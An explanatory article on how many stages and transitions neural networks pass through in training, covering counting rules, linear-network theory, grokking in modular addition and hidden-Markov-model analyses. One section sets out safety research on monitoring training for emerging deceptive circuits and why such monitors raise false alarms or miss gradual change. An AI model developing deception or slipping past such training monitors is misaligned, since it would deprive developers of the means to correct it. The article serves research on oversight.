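# How many developmental stages and transitions a neural network passes through during training

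## What stages, plateaus and transitions are, and why their number matters

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters, and networks often improve unevenly as it proceeds. Performance on a task may stay flat for thousands of updates and then rise within a few hundred, and researchers have found internal mechanisms that form in similarly short windows. Many researchers therefore describe training as a series of developmental stages, like those of an embryo. The idea goes back at least to the 1990s (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*). Researchers' counts for broadly similar networks range from one sudden change per training run to hundreds. Much of this spread comes from differences in what they measured and how large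 a change had to be to count.

### Training, loss and checkpoints

Training usually starts from random parameters and repeats one operation, called a training step, many thousands of times. In each step, a program feeds the network a small batch of examples, computes how wrong the outputs are, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made them less wrong. The standard family of methods for choosing the shift is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), called "stochastic" because each batch is a random sample of the data.

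The loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives probability p to the token that does come next, its loss at that position is −log p. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1/50 gives a loss of about 3.9, a probability of 1/2 gives about 0.7, and a probability of 1 gives 0. A loss curve averages this quantity over many positions in many texts and plots it against training steps or the number of tokens processed. Multiplying steps by the batch size converts them to tokens, so at half a million tokens per batch, 2,000 steps process a billion tokens.

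Each training step overwrites the network's previous parameters, so anyone who wants to study the course of training has to save copies of them along the way, called checkpoints. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit public collections of checkpoints with making systematic study of training possible in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks. However, a change that starts and finishes between two consecutive checkpoints looks like a single jump, even if it was gradual, and two separate changes in the same gap look like one.

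Most research on language models concerns transformers, the design behind current AI assistants. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. In a standard layer, several attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and then another block transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and blocks all add their output to a shared running total, which later layers take as input. This addition lets researchers examine one attention head, one layer or one learned feature (a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept) apart from the rest. A component is any part that they can measure separately. A small model may have a handful of heads and a large one thousands, so large models have many more places to look for a change.

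### Plateaus, transitions and stages

A plateau is a stretch of training during which a measured quantity hardly changes. A transition is a stretch during which it changes quickly compared with the periods before and after.

Both definitions depend on the quantity being measured, since the loss may be on a plateau while an attention head is changing rapidly. They also depend on the time scale. Researchers often plot training time logarithmically, which gives the interval from step 1,000 to step 2,000 as much width as the interval from step 50,000 to step 100,000. A late change that looks abrupt on such a plot can look gradual on a linear one.

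A developmental stage is a stretch of training between two boundaries set by a stated rule. Hoogland and colleagues, for example, track the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of model complexity, through training. They smooth its curve lightly, compute the slope with respect to the logarithm of training time, and put a boundary wherever the size of the slope reaches a local minimum below a small threshold. Their boundaries therefore fall at brief pauses in the curve, and each stage contains a rise or a fall. Someone else could reasonably put the boundaries at the steepest points, which would make the flat stretches the stages. A curve that starts flat, jumps twice and ends flat has two stages if it is cut at the pauses and three if it is cut at the jumps.

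The measured quantity, the detection method and the settings together make up a counting rule. More smoothing merges neighbouring changes, and a looser threshold includes smaller pauses, so the count can change even when the network and its training data stay the same. A count of stages therefore means little without its rule.

### Loss, behaviour and internal structure

Some researchers count jumps in the loss. A transition that affects enough of the text produces a bump in the overall loss curve, where the curve's slope has a local peak. Barez and colleagues call this the crudest method available because most transitions are too small to show up in the curve, so a curve without bumps is not evidence that there were no transitions.

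Others give every checkpoint the same grammar questions or sums and count changes in the score. The scoring method can itself create a jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right independently with the same probability, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer. As that probability climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.95, the share of perfect answers goes from 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent to 60 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the reported sudden emergence of abilities was an artefact of this kind. Barez and colleagues accept the explanation for some cases but reject it as a general account, because later work also found sharp changes in continuous measures, including the loss on single examples.

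A third group looks for changes in internal structure, such as an attention head taking on a specialised role. The best-known case is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

These kinds of change need not happen at the same time. In grokking, accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after the network has fitted its training examples, but the mechanism responsible grows gradually before the jump. In other cases, many attention heads each change slowly but together produce a sharp change in performance, so no single component jumps. Behaviour can also stay constant while other components replace the ones that produce it. Three researchers could therefore apply careful rules to the same run, each to a different kind of quantity, and report three different numbers of transitions without contradicting one another.

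### Sudden changes inside a smooth average

Counts also differ because of averaging. For example, a model might learn two skills, closing brackets and carrying digits in addition, each of which matters for 2 tokens in every 1,000. It might acquire the first around step 2,000 and the second around step 6,000, with the loss on the relevant tokens dropping from 5 to 1 within 100 steps each time. Separate plots of the two losses would each show a sharp drop.

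Each cliff lowers the overall average by 4 × 0.002, or 0.008. If slow improvement on everything else lowers the average by 0.01 every 100 steps, the curve falls by 0.018 instead of 0.01 in each of the two critical windows. Random variation of 0.02 between one measurement and the next would be enough to hide the difference. A researcher would therefore count no cliffs in the average but two in separate curves for each skill.

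When a network learns many skills, even the steady background decline in loss may consist of small, sudden drops. Barez and colleagues describe one such theory, the quantisation model, in which a network learns discrete units of capability at different times because they occur at different frequencies in the data, yet the total loss still falls smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that such breakthroughs occur frequently throughout training and that the loss obscures them by collapsing all variation into one number. But the loss would also fall smoothly if the network learned every skill gradually, so the curve alone cannot show which happened. Finding out requires breaking the loss into parts and examining them.

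### What "phase transition" means

Papers on training often call a sudden change a phase transition, a term from physics, where its meaning is stricter. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates it with a bucket of water that freezes on a winter day. Physicists describe such a system by its free energy, a function of temperature. At a first-order phase transition, this function is continuous but has a kink, a point where it has no derivative. At a second-order transition, the function has a first derivative but no second derivative. A true kink appears only in the mathematical limit of infinitely many molecules, and with any finite number the function has a very sharp bend instead. A bucket holds around 10²⁵ molecules, so the difference doesn't matter in practice.

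Finite size matters more in a neural network. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a theoretical treatment of how one type of attention head emerges, notes that transitions soften at finite size and can become sharp only as the system grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) turns this into a criterion for calling a change a phase transition. Researchers should name an order parameter, a number that is small in one regime and large in the other, and show that it changes more sharply as network width, data or computation increases, so a steep curve from one network is not enough. The order parameter should preferably differ from the test score whose jump needs explaining, because otherwise the jump may be a property of the test.

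Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded, offers another strict sense. It concerns Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings and updates it as data arrive. For a region of similar settings the theory defines a free energy F, and the region's probability is proportional to e^(−F). After n examples, to a good approximation,

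F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss per example at the best point of the region and λ is its LLC. Low loss and low complexity both make a region more probable, but the loss term grows faster with n. Suppose that region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A and an LLC 5 higher. B overtakes A when 0.01n exceeds 5 log n, at about 4,200 examples. Leaving aside the smaller terms, the odds at 3,000 examples are more than 20,000 to 1 in favour of A, and at 5,500 they are about 150,000 to 1 in favour of B. Nearly all the probability has moved from one kind of solution to another over a modest increase in data.

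That is a genuine transition, but it happens in a distribution over every possible network as the amount of data grows, whereas SGD moves a single network along a single path. *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a July 2023 research agenda that builds on Watanabe's theory, concedes that phase transitions during training have an "unclear scientific status" because physics has no notion of a phase transition in an individual particle, and one training run resembles one particle. The agenda still conjectures that most of the changes researchers call phase transitions during training are genuine ones in Watanabe's sense. The two kinds of transition are plausibly related, since the shape of the loss as a function of the parameters governs both, but a steep curve is not enough to establish the link.

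Researchers now mostly use "phase transition" loosely. Barez and colleagues apply the term to qualitative shifts in behaviour or internal representations, without assuming that these shifts are simultaneous or discontinuous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes it as a metaphor, because deep learning operates far from thermodynamic equilibrium. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, likewise write of analogies. They add that the model determines whether there is a sharp transition in one much-discussed change, from a regime in which a network's features barely move to one in which its neurons specialise. The loose sense is legitimate, but a paper that reports several "phase transitions" may be reporting several S-shaped curves, in which case their number depends on the counting rule.

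### Why anyone wants the number

Interest in transitions comes partly from AI safety, because if a capability can appear within a short stretch of training, a reassuring test result at one checkpoint is weak evidence about the next. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* proposed following the formation of internal structure one transition at a time, tracing each change to a subset of the parameters, and ideally intervening in or aborting training when dangerous structure, such as a capacity for deception, begins to form. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) similarly suggests that if researchers could identify a circuit for deception, meaning a group of components that together produce it, they could watch for its formation and penalise it. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training over repairing finished models, proposes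 more modest uses. For example, developers who noticed a model starting to memorise sensitive text could change the data before the memorisation set in.

A monitor of this kind responds to change, and most change during training is ordinary learning, such as learning to close brackets. Unless the monitor's designers know beforehand what the dangerous structure looks like, a person or some slower form of analysis has to examine every transition it detects. A team can investigate five transitions per run, but would find it much harder to investigate hundreds spread over many components.

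*Towards Developmental Interpretability* says its programme could fail if transitions are either "too frequent" or too infrequent. In the first case, they might occur almost constantly in some part of the network, with no effective way to sort them. In the second, most of the important structure might form gradually, and the monitor would give no warning when one was needed. *Announcing Timaeus*, which introduced a research organisation that took up the programme later in 2023, said the strongest critique its authors knew of was that nobody yet knew how common transitions were or whether they were a good target for safety work.

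Unwanted alarms can come from benign transitions, which are real changes in the network that aren't dangerous, or from ordinary fluctuation (noise). Averaging over more test data reduces the alarms from noise, but not those from benign transitions, and it may well reveal more such transitions.

How much this matters in practice depends on what signs the monitor can use. Barez and colleagues outline a procedure in which developers track a quantity across checkpoints, fix an acceptable range in advance, intervene when the quantity leaves it, and then test the model again. They know of no published system that carries out the whole procedure at scale. Nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning is retrospective, because researchers analysed a finished mechanism and then searched the saved checkpoints for its beginnings. During a live run the finished mechanism does not exist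 yet, so a monitor for an unfamiliar danger would have to rely on more general signs of change, which harmless learning also produces.

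## Deep linear networks, where the number of steps can be calculated

Counts of transitions in a language model are hard to check because nobody knows the true number. In deep linear networks, which are too simple for practical use, researchers can calculate the number of steps by solving the equations that govern training. The solution also gives the time of each step and how much it lowers the loss, so researchers can study how a run with a known number of steps looks to an outside observer.

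### Modes and their strengths

A linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another and does nothing else. With two layers, the output is y = W₂W₁x, where x is the input, W₁ contains the weights into the hidden layer, and W₂ contains the weights out of it. W₂W₁ is itself a single matrix, so the second layer doesn't let the network compute anything new. But it changes how the network learns, because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights.

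The input-output correlation matrix records how strongly each input number goes together with each output number across the training examples. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into independent patterns called modes. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its singular value s is the strength of that link. For example, if the inputs identified living things and the outputs listed their properties, the strongest mode might link the difference between animals and plants to the many properties that only one of the two groups has. A weaker mode might link the difference between birds and fish to wings and gills.

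Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such a network learns its modes. They assumed whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the correlation matrix contains everything in the data that affects training. They also assumed a learning rate small enough to treat training as continuous, and starting weights already aligned with the modes, so that the modes don't interfere with each other.

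Let a(t) be the strength with which the network represents a mode at time t. It starts at a small value a₀ and obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The solution is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

While a is tiny, its growth rate is about 2sa/τ, so a doubles at regular intervals but stays too small to affect the loss for a long time. The growth becomes visible when a approaches the size of s, and then stops as the factor (s − a) shrinks to zero. This S-shaped rise comes earlier for stronger modes.

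Each distinct strength therefore produces one step. Modes of equal strength that start from the same value rise together in a single step. The number of hidden units limits the number of steps, since a network with fewer hidden units than modes learns only the strongest modes, one per unit.

The assumption about starting weights matters little. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree of categories. The modes closely followed the predicted curves, though competition between them caused some delay. A network with a nonlinear tanh function in its hidden layer behaved similarly on the same task, but the researchers warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

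### The same three modes with one plateau or three

In a network with three modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, the removable squared error is the sum of (s − a)² over the modes. It starts near 21 and falls to about 5, 1 and then 0 as the modes rise in turn. By the formula, each mode reaches half its final strength at time (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). It takes about 2.2τ/s to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final strength, whatever the value of a₀.

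| Strength | Halfway point, a₀ = 0.001 | 10 to 90 per cent | Halfway point, a₀ = 0.000001 | 10 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04τ | 0.76τ to 1.31τ | 1.90τ | 1.63τ to 2.17τ |
| 2 | 1.90τ | 1.35τ to 2.45τ | 3.63τ | 3.08τ to 4.18τ |
| 1 | 3.45τ | 2.35τ to 4.55τ | 6.91τ | 5.81τ to 8.01τ |

With the larger starting value, there is almost no gap between the rises. The slope of the loss stays above about three quarters of its next peak between drops, so the loss falls at a fairly steady rate. With the smaller starting value, the slope falls below a tenth of its next peak between drops, which produces clear plateaus.

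If a plateau is any period when the slope is less than a tenth of the next peak slope, the first run has one plateau, at the start of training, and the second has three. But both networks learned the same three modes in the same order. The starting value a₀ changes the count because the wait before each rise grows with ln(1/a₀), while the rise itself takes no longer.

### Many steps that add up to a smooth curve

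Modes of similar strength rise at overlapping times even when the starting value is tiny. With a₀ at one millionth, a mode of strength 1 finishes rising before the next mode begins only if the next mode's strength is below about 0.70.

With 31 modes instead of three, of strength 4, 3.9, 3.8 and so on down to 1, the halfway points fill the same interval, from 1.90τ to 6.91τ. The first two halfway points are less than 0.05τ apart, but each of those modes takes about 0.55τ to rise, so about a dozen modes are rising at once near the beginning and about four near the end. After the first plateau, the loss curve therefore shows a single continuous drop. Anyone who knows the modes can still track each one's strength and count 31 rises.

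If the strengths follow a power law, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the starting value is the same, the first three modes rise one at a time, the fourth begins to rise before the third has finished, and later modes overlap more and more. The loss remaining after K modes are learned is about 1/K, and the time needed to reach mode K is roughly proportional to K, so the later part of the loss curve falls roughly as 1/t.

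The loss of large language models also falls along smooth power laws as their size and training data grow. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that these laws may arise from many small transitions, as the quantisation model also proposes. The calculation shows that this explanation is possible, but not that it is correct.

### What fixes the number of steps in other networks

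The plateaus in the three-mode example occur near saddle points. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, as at a minimum, but the loss still falls in at least one direction. Training slows near the saddle point until the weights have moved far enough along that direction to escape. Researchers call a series of such escapes saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended this account to several kinds of network. If a narrow network has reached the best solution it can express, adding a unit with all its weights at zero leaves its function unchanged and its gradient at zero, but the wider network can usually improve by using the new unit. A wide network therefore has saddle points that correspond to the solutions of narrower ones. When it passes near them in order during training,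 each transition adds one or a few effective units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads.

Researchers have identified two mechanisms that keep the steps apart. In linear networks, differences between the singular values of the data separate the steps. In linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the usual softmax normalisation, the random starting weights separate them. Heads with larger weights grow faster, so the head with the largest starting weights pulls far ahead of the others.

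Their simulations used data with three singular values and separated the two mechanisms. When the values were made equal, the linear network kept only its first plateau and then learned all three directions in one step. The same change only shortened the plateaus in linear attention. Adding hidden units barely altered the linear network's loss curve, but adding heads to linear attention shortened its plateaus, because the largest random starting values tend to be closer together when there are more heads. A bigger model may therefore show fewer distinct plateaus even though it has just as much to learn.

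Small differences in architecture matter too. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained linear attention on sequences of paired numbers. Each sequence followed a new linear rule, which the model had to infer from the earlier pairs to predict the last value. An attention head uses two matrices, the key and the query, to select which positions to draw on, and theorists often merge them into one for convenience.

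The loss had a single abrupt drop with merged matrices. With separate matrices of rank one (each having one nonzero singular value), it had D drops, where D is the number of dimensions in each input. Each of these D drops corresponded to one principal component, an independent direction in which the inputs vary. For D = 4, there are 16 fixed points, where the gradient is zero, and training visited five of them. Both versions ended at the same solution, so the finished model doesn't reveal how many drops occurred.

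The rank of the key and query matrices also changed the number of plateaus. With D = 8, Zhang and colleagues found eight plateaus at rank one, four conspicuous ones at rank two and two at rank four. Each head has a single value weight, which scales the head's output and is shared by all its key-query pairs. Once that weight has grown for the first pair, the head's remaining pairs follow quickly. They also saw the contrast between one drop and several when they restored the softmax.

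*Alternating Gradient Flows* gives a way to predict when steps happen in two-layer networks and how many there are. Units with weights near zero are dormant, and each slowly turns towards the direction that would best reduce the remaining error. The first to reach a set size becomes active, the loss drops while all active units readjust, and the process repeats with the remaining error. For linear networks with unwhitened inputs, Kunin and colleagues conjecture that training still adds one rank at a time. The number of steps would then be at most the smallest of the input size, hidden width and output size. Their simulations agreed well with the conjecture, but they have not proved it.

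They also applied the method to addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock. When they encoded the numbers with three waves of different frequency and size, the network learned the three frequencies one after another, starting with the largest wave's.

### Gradual rank increase in transformers

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* that a restricted kind of transformer learns in steps. Its attention matrices are diagonal, and only its attention weights are trained, all starting near zero at a scale α. Its other operations are smooth, which excludes the common ReLU function, and training follows the gradient continuously. The proof also assumes that no two weights become active at the same moment and that the active weights settle into a stable position on every plateau.

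Under these conditions, each stage begins with a plateau during which some dormant weights grow exponentially. The plateau lasts until one weight reaches ordinary size, which takes time proportional to log(1/α). The loss then falls over a period that does not lengthen as α shrinks. Cutting α from a thousandth to a millionth therefore roughly doubles the length of each plateau but leaves the drops about as long. In each stage, the rank of one matrix product in one head rises by at most one. The assumption that weights never tie matters for the count because it rules out the merging that equal singular values cause in linear networks.

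Boix-Adserà and colleagues then trained vision transformers on images and the language model GPT-2 on text without these simplifications, using the standard Adam optimiser and training every layer. They measured the stable rank of the change in the attention matrices since the start of training. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. For example, singular values of 4, 2 and 1 give a stable rank of 21/16, or about 1.3, although the ordinary rank is 3. The stable rank rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the starting weights. This supports the idea that attention grows more complex during training, but a smooth measure averaged over all the heads in a layer does not show how many separate steps there were.

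*Focus and Dilution* (2026), a more recent analysis of attention, also derives a first stage that lasts for a time of order log(1/ε), where ε is the starting scale. During that stage, two of the model's weight matrices rapidly take on a rank-one structure, while the query and key matrices stay close to their starting size. A researcher who measured only the query and key matrices would therefore miss the first transition.

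### How far the assumptions hold in ordinary training

Ordinary training most often breaks the assumption that the starting weights are small. When Zhang and colleagues raised the starting scale from 0.02 to 0.8 in their experiments on linear attention, the plateaus shortened. At the top of the range, the plateaus disappeared and the loss fell along an exponential curve. Practical starting scales often lie between these extremes and give loss curves that look like a blend of the two. The paper compares these blended curves to those seen when induction heads form. Boix-Adserà and colleagues likewise found that stepwise growth in a vision transformer was clearer when they shrank the starting weights below their default scale.

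A linear network can also learn in steps when its initial weights are large, if they have low rank. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias*, Zhang and colleagues started a network from such weights. The loss fell without an initial plateau, then went through plateaus and drops as before.

Nonlinear activation functions can also break the pattern. The same paper argues that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general, although Saxe and colleagues found a good match for one of them. The two results are compatible because tanh is almost linear for small inputs, so a tanh network can behave like a linear one early in training and on suitable tasks.

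For deep networks, the theory covers less of training. The paper's analysis of how training moves between saddles applies to two layers, and its extension to more layers is a conjecture supported by simulations. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* analyzes the escape from the first saddle and only suggests that later saddles follow. It proves that in the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other in that layer, so the guaranteed ratio at layer 16 is only two.

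Language models also differ in that they train on noisy batches with optimisers such as Adam. Boix-Adserà and colleagues note that their proof does not cover losses with exponential-like tails, a class that includes the −log p loss of language models. The theory describes how complexity increases, so it does not predict the stages of falling complexity that researchers have measured in some small language models.

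Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that practical loss curves often have no visible steps. Either the theory does not apply to those runs, or the steps are too many and too close together to see. In a linear network, a researcher can find out which by tracking the known modes. Nobody has a comparable list of modes for a language model. Barez and colleagues say that the link between saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the specialisation of attention heads is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

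## Modular addition: one sudden jump that has been counted in several ways

Researchers have worked out how small transformers trained on modular addition compute their answers, so they can search earlier checkpoints for parts of that algorithm. This is close to knowing the modes of a linear network. Even so, they have described nearly identical training runs as two events, three phases or six states.

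Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 equals 7. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible pairs of numbers to add, few enough for a small network to memorise the ones it sees.

### Two jumps in accuracy

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported a delayed jump in accuracy, which they called grokking, in networks trained on small datasets generated by rules of this kind. Accuracy on unseen examples sometimes rose from chance to perfect, and the rise took longer when the training set was smaller.

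Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied the effect in a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30 per cent of the sums for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. The network soon reached 100 per cent accuracy on these sums but did poorly on the rest until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on those also rose to nearly 100 per cent. Counting jumps in accuracy gives two, memorisation and generalisation.

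Whether the jumps are separate depends on the amount of training data. Nanda and colleagues saw a delay between them when they trained the network on 30 to 50 per cent of the sums. With 60 per cent or more, the network generalised immediately, so the two jumps merged. With 10 or 20 per cent, it memorised its examples but had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. The delayed jump also required regularisation, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

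According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and others explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, which differ in efficiency under weight decay. They used this account to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised falls back on memorisation when training continues on a smaller dataset, and their experiments confirmed the prediction. Such a run would contain a third jump, this time downwards.

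### The algorithm in the finished network

The trained network treats addition as rotation. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The first weight matrix converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The attention heads and neurons then combine them through identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

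Finally, the output layer gives every candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

A single frequency gives too many wrong answers nearly the same score as the right one. At frequency k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is about 0.01, against 2 for the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues' main network added up five of the 56 distinct frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

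They checked this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. The loss rose significantly when they removed any one of the five, and fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything else.

### Three phases, or four

Nanda and colleagues then built two measures for every checkpoint. For restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the output and measured how well these predicted the answers. For excluded loss, they removed the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training sums. Memorised answers draw on many frequencies, so removing five should barely affect them, but a network that relies on the general algorithm should fail without them. The team also tracked the sum of the squared weights.

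On this evidence they divided training into three phases:

- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss stayed high. The network was fitting its examples without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400.** Training loss and test loss were flat, but excluded loss rose, restricted loss began to fall and the weights shrank. The general algorithm was gradually taking over from the memorised answers.
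- **Cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000.** Test loss dropped suddenly, and the weights shrank sharply as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

The three phases roughly match the first three stretches of the accuracy curves, which jump, stay flat, jump again and stay flat. Nanda and colleagues also mark a final stable phase in their plots, so the same boundaries give four stages if one includes the last 26,000 epochs.

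Their main discovery was that much of the important change happened during the long flat stretch in the middle. When they restricted the output to the key frequencies, accuracy improved earlier than it did in the full network. The visible jump therefore came when the memorised answers stopped interfering, after the algorithm had formed.

Four more runs with different random seeds went through the same phases. All five runs had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but they reached the later phase boundaries at different times. Averaging the runs would therefore blur the second jump more than the first.

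Both measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues suggest instead computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. Researchers could do this during training, but they would still need to know that the network would use frequencies at all. The two measures also did not predict when the jump would come.

Later work shows that the three phases may not apply to every network that groks. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), researchers trained many copies of a transformer with about 12,000 parameters. The copies did not arrange numbers on the circle that Nanda and colleagues had found, so measures based on that circle would not suit them. The researchers also withdrew three conclusions based on single runs, including that training on a GPU suppresses grokking, after more seeds showed that the apparent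 effects came from chance differences between runs.

An accuracy jump may not reflect a new circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) covers transformers that combine memorised facts to answer questions. The models that had grokked followed the same internal reasoning paths as those that had not. In some models that reuse the same parameters across layers, accuracy jumped without the expected circuit forming. The number of accuracy jumps can therefore be higher or lower than the number of new circuits.

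### Whether the frequencies form together

Nanda and colleagues plotted how much each of the five frequencies contributed to the output during training. They describe smooth growth in each, with bends that match the phase boundaries. They do not report five separate jumps, which could have been counted as separate transitions within circuit formation. This suggests that the frequencies formed over the same long period, though perhaps at different paces.

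Kunin and colleagues did see separate steps, but their encoding used waves of sizes 10, 5 and 2.5, which favoured learning some frequencies before others. The usual encoding gives each number its own input, which is equivalent to using waves of equal size at every frequency, so it favours no particular order. In Nanda and colleagues' other four runs, the networks used different frequencies, and three or four of them instead of five, so the random starting weights probably help determine which frequencies a network uses.

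Researchers are still working out how this selection happens. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyzes theoretically how the weights at each frequency change during training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) seeks to explain why the frequencies develop almost independently by examining how the training data shape the gradient. Independent frequencies could rise at different times, like the modes of a linear network, or together if they started from similar values.

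Nanda and colleagues found a clearer series of separate transitions in ordinary addition of five-digit numbers. The answer has six tokens, and the loss on each token dropped separately. One drop, around step 270, was not visible in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of another that began around step 150. These runs used new examples throughout, so training and test loss fell together and there was no grokking.

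### Six states and several paths

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a counting rule that requires no knowledge of the algorithm. They trained the modular addition transformer with 40 random seeds and calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, including the mean, the variance, several measures of overall size, and properties of the weight matrices' singular values. They then fitted a hidden Markov model (HMM) to the resulting sequences.

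An HMM treats each checkpoint as belonging to one of K unobserved states. Each state has a typical value for every statistic and a typical pattern of variation around these values. The model also includes the probability of moving from each state to each other state between consecutive checkpoints. A fitting algorithm adjusts these numbers to make the observed sequences as probable as possible. The fitted model then assigns a state to each checkpoint, and a boundary falls wherever the assigned state changes.

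More states always allow a closer fit to the data used for fitting, so Hu and colleagues chose K with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). In its standard form,

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L,

where p is the number of adjustable parameters in the HMM, n is the number of observations, and L is the likelihood, or the probability density that the model assigns to the data. The best model has the lowest BIC. An extra state is therefore worth including only if it improves the fit by more than its parameters cost.

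For modular addition, this procedure chose six states. But individual runs did not pass through all six in order. All began in state 1 and reached low loss in state 3, and Hu and colleagues highlight three of the paths between them:

- 1→3, the fastest of the three, has two states and one boundary.
- 1→2→3 has three states and two boundaries.
- 1→5→2→3, the slowest, has four states and three boundaries.

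The state numbers are only labels. The paths differed in how far the L2 norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights, fell after state 1. It fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the fast path and by either 0.59 or 2.08 on the slower paths, which suggests that generalisation comes late when the drop is either too small or too large.

The boundaries between states do not match the two jumps in accuracy. Memorisation happened entirely within state 1, so no boundary marks the first jump. The slower runs crossed extra boundaries but reached the same final performance.

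Hu and colleagues call states 2 and 5 detours, because some runs skipped them and runs that spent longer in them generalised later. The share of checkpoints that a run spent in each state accounted for about 98 per cent of the variation in when it generalised. They calculated these shares from complete runs, so this was not a forecast. A network that takes longer to generalise will also spend more checkpoints in whatever state it is in before then, so the close match does not show that the detours caused the delay.

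### States in smooth training

Hu and colleagues also applied the method to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They trained 40 copies of ResNet18, a standard image network. Training was smooth and barely depended on the random seed. The HMM still divided it into five states, which all 40 runs visited in the same order. The overall size of the weights grew at every boundary, and neighbouring states looked similar.

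This can happen because an HMM represents gradual change as a series of discrete states. If a statistic rises steadily from 0 to 10, a single state centred on 5 describes most checkpoints poorly. Five states centred on 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 fit much better, even though the statistic never jumps. Saving checkpoints more often would tend to produce more states, because the gain in fit grows roughly in proportion to the number of checkpoints, while the penalty for each parameter grows only with the logarithm of that number. A state boundary therefore shows that the statistics have changed enough to justify another state, but the change may have been gradual.

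Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the L2 norm. They also tested two other tasks: sparse parities, where the network must find the three relevant bits in a string of 40, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Task | States, 14 statistics | States, L2 norm only | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 6 | 15 | several |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | 5 | one |
| Sparse parities | 6 | 13 | several |
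| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 10 | one |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 5 | 15 | several |
| MNIST | 6 | 11 | one |

With fewer statistics, the HMM used more states every time. Part of the reason may be that each extra state then adds fewer parameters. Going from five to six states adds 130 parameters with 14 statistics and a full description of how they vary together, but only 13 with one statistic. For 10,000 observations, the sixth state must therefore raise ln L by about 600 in the first case but only 60 in the second, although 14 statistics also give it more variation to explain.

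The number of states is also a poor guide to how abrupt training was. To destabilise training on CIFAR-100, Hu and colleagues removed batch normalisation and residual connections, two features that smooth training. Some runs then stagnated for many updates before they generalised. The HMM still had five states, but the paths through them now forked. Runs that took the fast path converged after about 3,500 steps on average, and those that took the slow one after about 7,300.

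The method can also detect differences that the loss does not show. Hu and colleagues applied it to five training runs of the language model BERT. Two runs took one path and three took another, although the loss fell at about the same rate in all five. Other researchers later used HMM states to describe fifty training runs of the Pythia language models.

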